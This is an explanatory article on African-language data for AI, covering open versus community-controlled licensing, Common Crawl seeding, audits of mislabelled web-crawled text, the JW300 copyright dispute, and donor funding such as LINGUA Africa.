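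Deshni Govender, of the German development programme FAIR Forward, pointed out that extraction also happens within African countries, "under the guise of open collaboration". Govender suggested borrowing from the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty under which users of plants, animals and microorganisms share the benefits with those who provide them. Viola Ochola, an access-to-information official in Kenya, wanted communities to control their data from collection to use, with strict laws to protect them. Ochola added that remote communities without digital infrastructure would struggle to take part.

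Samuel Rutunda, of the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda, gave the most encouraging account of an open platform. The company started working with Common Voice when Rwanda had no AI policy or industry. Rutunda said that officials want proof that language technology works, but someone has to take a chance before that proof exists.

Elikplim Sabblah, FAIR Forward's adviser in Ghana, spoke well of NOODL but ended by arguing for openness. Sabblah reasoned that proverbs and stories have no private owner in African oral tradition, so data and models should be "open access to all". The Masakhane Hub starts from a similar idea of shared language but concludes that communities should have local control. Sabblah's argument is incomplete, because a custom of sharing within a community does not by itself extend to a foreign company.

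No panellist defended CC0 outright. The organisers had chosen its harms as a theme, and according to the Internet Governance Forum programme, CC0 could "inadvertently marginalize communities", so the panel is a poor guide to how common each view is.

Creative Commons, the organisation that wrote CC0 and CC BY, accepts part of the criticism. At the July 2025 workshop, its representative Sarah Pearson said the licences had made reuse easier but were not designed to govern machine learning. According to CIPIT's summary, they do not address data sovereignty, privacy or economic reciprocity. Creative Commons is developing CC Signals, machine-readable labels with which a dataset's steward can ask AI developers for credit, contributions to the community or reinvestment. Participants questioned whether anyone could enforce these labels. Pearson preferred technical standards to expanding legal rights,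 so the labels would depend largely on AI companies choosing to comply.

At the same workshop, Marivate objected to funders who require openness without considering how data projects will sustain themselves. This is a narrower objection than opposing openness itself, and is consistent with his having released data under both CC BY and NOODL.

### Getting African languages into large training sets

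People who speak Setswana or Hausa already use general-purpose AI systems, whichever licence their local researchers prefer. Systems trained on little text or speech in a language serve its speakers badly. In 2025 Semafor reported, citing *Nature*, that ChatGPT recognised only 10–20% of requests in Hausa, which has more than 90 million speakers. Newer models may well do better, but *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages*, a 2026 review, counted 41 supported African languages and put the unsupported share above 98%.

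Further training on Swivuriso cut Whisper's error rate on Setswana from 223% to 13%. (The rate can exceed 100% because words the model invents count as errors.) Developers of a popular system can make such improvements for all its users, but only if they have the data and choose to use it. African researchers also depend on large systems. The Swivuriso team, for example, used Meta's translation model and OpenAI's GPT-4 to sort its reading material by topic.

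Text for these systems comes largely from the web, and much of it from Common Crawl, a free public archive of billions of pages. African languages make up 0.057% of those pages, according to *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026) by Data Science for Social Impact, the Pretoria lab behind Swivuriso and *Mafoko*. The lab's AfirkaLLM project is building data and models for 40 African languages.

Some text was already in the archive but mislabelled, such as Hausa pages marked as Arabic. The lab helped build a test of 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages and dialects, which speakers had labelled by hand. Specialised language-identification tools scored about 24 points higher on it than the biggest general-purpose AI models, so better labelling could recover some of the missing text.

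The lab also enlarged the crawl itself. Eighty-five contributors in 19 countries chose 700 web addresses in 34 languages where Common Crawl's software would start. The number of African domains in the late-2025 crawl rose 38-fold, and the archive gained 343,000 African-language pages. The number of Setswana pages nearly quadrupled. The team shortlisted 892,000 pages and kept the 109,062 for which two independent detectors agreed on the language.

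These are under 1% of the documents in the final collection. Other groups had already released most of its main sources, so it also shows how much work open licensing saves later researchers. After removing short and duplicate documents, the team had 16.5 million documents in 256 languages. They contain 18.6 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, while general-purpose models train on trillions.

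Large-scale collection has done little for the smallest languages. Afrikaans and Kiswahili account for about half the tokens, while 173 languages together make up 0.1%. Languages with almost nothing online need people to record or write new material, as the smaller community projects do.

The team keeps each source's licence and records where the text came from, so no single licence covers the collection and users have to follow the conditions of every source they draw on. The seeding campaign is hard to reverse. Speakers chose the websites, which gave them more say than web-crawling usually does, but once a page is in Common Crawl, AI developers anywhere can take it without asking them. Speakers may get better systems in return, but they have less to bargain with.

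Google makes the developer's case for large-scale collection. In February 2026 it launched WAXAL, an open speech dataset covering 21 African languages. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* describes "a lack of accessible, high-quality speech data" as the main barrier to useful voice technology in sub-Saharan Africa. Whisper's improvement on Setswana supports this, though Google also stands to gain from data it can use without negotiating. *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* also lists very high computing costs as a barrier, and Google can afford these while a lab in Pretoria or Accra often can't.

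## What the evidence shows about web-crawled text, consent and benefit

### Does crawled text serve small languages?

A large crawl helps a language only if the text labelled as that language is really in it. For *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), a team of Google staff, Masakhane members and academics, including Orife, checked the language labels in five public collections of web text. They took random samples of 100 lines from the files for individual languages, and 51 volunteers marked each line as acceptable, wrongly translated, in the wrong language or not language at all. A journal published the audit in 2022.

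Of the 205 files, 87 had less than 50% usable text and 15 had none. Files for African languages, including Lingala, Somali, Setswana and Wolof, were among the worst. In mC4, which Google used to train a multilingual model, much of the text labelled Shona was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labelled Hawaiian was Twi. In one matched pair of sentences, the English named Boris Johnson as Britain's prime minister, while the Dutch named Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. A system trained on such pairs may produce fluent translations that get the facts wrong.

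The collections look much better if larger languages count for more:

| Collection | Acceptable text, all languages counted equally | Acceptable text, languages weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 29% | 54% |
| ParaCrawl | 76% | 83% |
| WikiMatrix | 24% | 51% |
| OSCAR | 87% | 99% |
| mC4 | 72% | 93% |

Eight European languages supply over 63% of mC4's sentences, and their text is nearly perfect. A developer who checks sentences at random will mostly see those eight. If a collection had 99 million good sentences in one language and 100,000 useless ones in each of nine others, about 99% of its sentences would be good, but nine of its ten languages would have no usable text.

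Kreutzer and colleagues made sure to include the smallest files rather than choosing languages at random, which makes the collections look worse. They also told volunteers to be forgiving, which makes the collections look better. The totals are therefore rough, but these choices can't easily explain why some files had no usable text.

The team tried cleaning the noisy files in CCAligned with a stronger language-identification model. This raised the median share of correct text from 14% to 44%, but with a 77.5% loss in recall, so most of the good sentences were thrown away too. The share of correct text rose from 8% to 80% for Lingala and from 2% to 33% for Oromo, but each lost half its good sentences. These two results probably rest on very few lines. If 8 lines in a sample of 100 are good, a filter that keeps 4 of them and one bad line scores 80%, and one good Oromo line out of three gives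 33%. The team estimated that the filter left about 3,000 sentences of Lingala and 1,000 of Oromo, likely too few to build anything with.

Kreutzer and colleagues warned of "representation washing", in which a dataset that lists hundreds of languages gives an impression of progress and fairness even if many of its files are junk. In an extreme case, JW300, the religious corpus that Masakhane used, appeared to cover 48 sign languages, but those files contained ordinary text, mostly English or Spanish, probably because the crawler had picked up pages with sign-language videos. Junk data can also make a language seem harder than it is, because models trained on that data may fail.

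Crawled text can still be useful. For 21 languages, the team compared a translation model's scores with the quality and quantity of its training data. The scores rose with the quality of the text (a rank correlation of 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match), more strongly with its quantity (0.66), and most strongly with the estimated number of good sentences (0.73). With so few languages, the differences between these correlations may not mean much, but they suggest a large, noisy dataset can be more useful than a tiny, clean one.

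The audit is also old now, and the tools have improved. The software behind mC4 could recognise only 107 languages, so it labelled text in an unsupported language as a similar-looking one, as happened with Kinyarwanda. *AfroScope* (2026) draws on language-identification data for 523 African languages. The old collections remain in use, though. Lombard and colleagues list CulturaX, a cleaned merger of mC4 and OSCAR, among the resources for their South African corpus.

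FineWeb2, a newer crawl, holds over 4 billion documents in languages other than English. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), less than 0.5% of it is in African languages, while Russian alone accounts for 13%. Those figures measure only quantity, and nobody appears to have published an audit of FineWeb2's African files on the scale of the 2021 one. That would be the natural next step, but a more decisive test would be to train the same model twice, once on crawled text and once on text that speakers produced for the same amount of money, and compare the results on human translations that are in neither set.

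The volunteers checked only the quality of the text, so even a good result would not show that anyone had agreed to its collection. A perfect filter would produce a clean Shona file, but Shona speakers would still have no say over who used it.

The audit also does not show that speakers must own the data for it to be good. When people who did not know a language judged whether lines in CCAligned were acceptable, they agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on average, and 72% for Yorùbá. Checking 100 lines per file would have been enough to identify many of the worst files.

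### Whose permission counts?

Željko Agić and Ivan Vulić crawled the JW300 corpus from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website and published it in 2019. *Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi* (2021) gives its size as 343 languages, 1,335,376 articles and just over 109 million sentences, with an average of about 100,000 matched sentences per language pair. Some later accounts misreport the 300-odd languages as 300 African languages. Orife and colleagues counted 101 African languages when they built the corpus into Masakhane's starter notebook. Orife's models for the Edoid languages also depended on JW300.

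Researchers knew that the text in JW300 was narrow in range. *AI4D* (2021), which describes a programme to create African datasets, gives the corpus's heavy religious bias as one of its motivations. Researchers seem to have worried less about whether using the corpus was legal. The Twi paper described it as free for all non-commercial use, although the publisher's website prohibited text and data mining. Lawyers at CIPIT, the Kenyan research centre, identified the problem in an audit that one account dates to 2023. Masakhane's organisers asked the publisher for permission, and it refused.

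Accounts of why the corpus was removed from OPUS, a large public library of parallel text, differ. van Gassen writes that it disappeared after a legal audit confirmed the breach of the website's terms. Okorie and Marivate attribute the removal to the copyright holder and cite a May 2023 article about the refusal. Neither source gives a date for the removal, and some of the data may have become unavailable earlier. *MMTAfrica* (2022) still used JW300 as its first source of parallel text. But according to a chapter of *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) about a news corpus from around the same time, the Luo and Luganda data was no longer available.

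Whether the crawl was lawful depends partly on where it happened. Under the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, research organisations may mine text they have lawful access to for scientific research, even if a website's terms forbid it. Others may mine text for any purpose unless the rights holder has opted out. In the United States the defence would be fair use, and judges have ruled both ways on AI training, depending on the facts. Most African countries have no clear equivalent, so a Masakhane volunteer in Nairobi had less protection than a university researcher in Berlin. The EU exceptions would have covered copying the text for analysis, but not publishing the copies.

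The publisher was entitled to refuse, but that didn't entitle it to speak for everyone who speaks Isoko or Urhobo. There is no sign that anyone consulted those speakers before the crawl or the removal, and they lost a source of translation tools because the law protected the publisher's rights. This makes JW300 an awkward example for supporters of data ownership, since the data was removed because its owner refused. It supports community control only if the right to refuse belongs to the speakers, and copyright doesn't give them that right.

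Okorie and Marivate point out that broadcasters, researchers, voice donors and the communities behind traditional stories want different things, and that a single open licence treats them all alike. They give the example of MakerereNLP, a set of East African text and speech data that included voice recordings people had donated for free. Its licence, CC BY-SA, lets a company sell products built from the recordings back to the donors, but its share-alike condition may also deter companies from building any.

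Experiments can't decide who *ought* to give permission, but interviews with speakers could show how often their wishes differ from those of the publisher or the collector. Better records would show who agreed to what. Current records are unreliable even for recent, well-funded work. Van Gassen found that the dataset card for WAXAL, Google's speech collection, contradicts its claim to a CC BY licence. In a collection of Congolese radio, 402 of the 405 source links no longer work, so users can't check the original terms.

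Creating new data with speakers avoids much of the problem with web-crawled text, but it is slow. For the news corpus, professional translators produced between 1,500 and 8,000 sentences per language, a small fraction of what JW300 typically offered. Everyone involved was a native speaker who knew the community. The project still took its source articles from news websites, in most languages by crawling one or two of them.

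### Does participation bring control and benefit?

Speakers who help to make a dataset don't necessarily decide what happens to it afterwards. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, used Masakhane's translation project as a case study and admired much of it. Members voted on agendas and had ways to object. But Birhane and colleagues warned that because the results were open, companies could use them to improve their own products without supporting the network or the speakers. Those who already had enough data and computing power might then benefit most, and corporations could become "the legitimate arbiters of African languages". Six of the seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind, and Birhane, the seventh, did the work as a DeepMind intern, so they presumably knew how such companies operate.

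Birhane and colleagues contrasted Masakhane with the Māori in New Zealand, who recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language over ten days in 2018 and then refused to give the data to companies. The Māori argued that sharing it would invite outsiders to shape the future of the language. Birhane and colleagues thought this project went further than the others in giving people a way to refuse. It would be hard to copy across Africa because it had one language and an organised community. Masakhane's volunteers work on dozens of languages, many of which have no organisation that could hold data for their speakers.

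The warning is about what could happen, and Birhane and colleagues do not identify a product that a company built from Masakhane's data. The lack of an example is weak evidence of safety, because outsiders can rarely trace a dataset once it has gone into a model. Okorie and Marivate report more than 500,000 downloads of Kencorpus, a community-made collection of Kenyan language data, but the count doesn't show how many of those downloads were by companies. To test the warning properly, researchers would need AI companies to disclose their training data, along with some measure of how much each dataset added to a product's revenue.

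The benefits to research are easier to see. In *Charting the Landscape of African NLP*, Alabi, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) reviewed 734 papers and found that annual output rose from about 47 in 2019 to more than 207 in 2023. They suggest that donor programmes, new multilingual resources and community groups such as Masakhane contributed to the growth, but they did not try to separate these causes. One co-author, David Adelani, is a Masakhane researcher. Most languages have gained little so far, with over 70% of the African languages and dialects in the review appearing in fewer than five papers.

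Researchers are also unrepresentative of a language's speakers. Mukhija, Choudhury and Bali (2021), in *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good*, called Masakhane's success "unparalleled" and noted that its technologists use the languages they work on. But they thought the network should talk to communities before setting its goals. They also thought it should meet people offline, since it ran on GitHub and Slack, which require a steady internet connection. They added that a speaker of a minority language may prefer tools in a majority language that offers better job prospects, and that a technologist who pushes the minority language on that person is overreaching.

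Mukhija and colleagues propose a remedy from economics, the choice experiment. Researchers would ask speakers to choose between realistic products, such as a spell checker in their own language for $100 or voice search in English for $30, and infer what people value from many such choices. Mukhija and colleagues admit that people may misjudge tools they have never used. Willingness to pay also depends on how much money people have, so poorer speakers could seem to care less. Even so, a choice experiment among Isoko speakers would provide better evidence of their wishes than another statement by researchers on their behalf.

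In a statement published by Research ICT Africa, the Masakhane African Languages Hub calls for decisions that bring together local linguists, "culturalists", tech builders, sociologists and civil society, with community members taking part in design and execution. This group is broader than software engineers, but most of the people the Hub names are professionals. Birhane and colleagues note that invitations to participate usually don't reach the worst-off, including people who can't read well or have no time to spare. They also argue that participation in a project can't replace democratic government on matters of major public concern.

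By September 2026, some African researchers thought the debate was too focused on data. In *An Introspective Look at the African AI Landscape*, Nigatu (2026) described a workshop at that year's Deep Learning Indaba in Lagos. Participants concluded that sovereignty also has to cover computing power, storage, research, policy and funding, and that communities need direct economic benefits. Nigatu called it "borderline theatrical" to add African languages to a large data collection without this.

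The participants disagreed about how to get there. Some pointed to the rapid progress of China and India, while others objected that this progress had harmed people and the environment, and that African AI should be allowed to grow more slowly, around community values. Several wanted African businesses and investors to replace Western funders. Nigatu also reported on the African AI Atlas, a project that looked for data beyond the usual repositories and found 7.5 times as much. If much of that material is usable, the shortage of African data partly reflects where people have looked. This account of the discussion is one organiser's summary, and it doesn't show how widely participants shared each view.

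The concern about funding is easy to support. Before the Hub took on its present role, Masakhane was in talks with a group of development funders about becoming a centre for African NLP, according to Devex's *Donors commit 10m to include African languages in AI models*. When the Hub called for datasets in 50 languages in January 2026, its backers were Google.org, the Gates Foundation and the British and Canadian development agencies, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative* (2026).

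LINGUA Africa, the Hub's grant programme, shows what such dependence can involve. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* set out these guideline limits:

| Type of project | Cash | Computing credits |
|---|---|---|
| Data creation | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Models or tools | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Practical applications | $250,000 | $400,000 |

The credits are for Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, so recipients of the largest awards could get more than 60% of their support as credits they can spend only with two of the funders' companies. The credits relieve the shortage of computing power that the Indaba participants complained about, at least for the length of the grant, but they don't give Africans any infrastructure of their own.

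The programme also expects every project to contribute "openly licensed resources" for others to reuse. This probably rules out releasing all of a project's data under terms like those of NOODL or Esethu, although the funders might accept such terms for some of it. A community that wanted to keep its recordings away from technology companies would have to think hard about whether to apply. The funders have therefore made a licensing decision that the Hub's idea of linguistic sovereignty would leave to local people.

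Who chose the projects is less clear. The Masakhane African Languages Hub's *Announcement successful applicants* says that the Hub leads the programme, while Microsoft's *Announcing LINGUA Africa Open Call Awardees* describes the Hub, Microsoft, Google.org and the Gates Foundation as joint founders and thanks Masakhane for its "support" in the selection. Most of the money is still going to organisations in Africa. Of the 26 winners, 21 are based there, three are in the United States, one is in France and one is in the United Arab Emirates. About 85% of the applications came from Africa, according to Brittle Paper. The grant contracts would be better evidence of control than these descriptions, because they should specify who owns the data and who can change its licence.

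African governments are another possible source of money. In July 2026, Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo joined the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, in a plan to build AI models for the continent. Whitehead (2026), in *GSMA and Five African Governments Launch ATLAS Umoja AI*, traced the plan to a Nigerian language model. State funding could reduce the influence of American donors, but it might also give governments more control over their citizens' language data.
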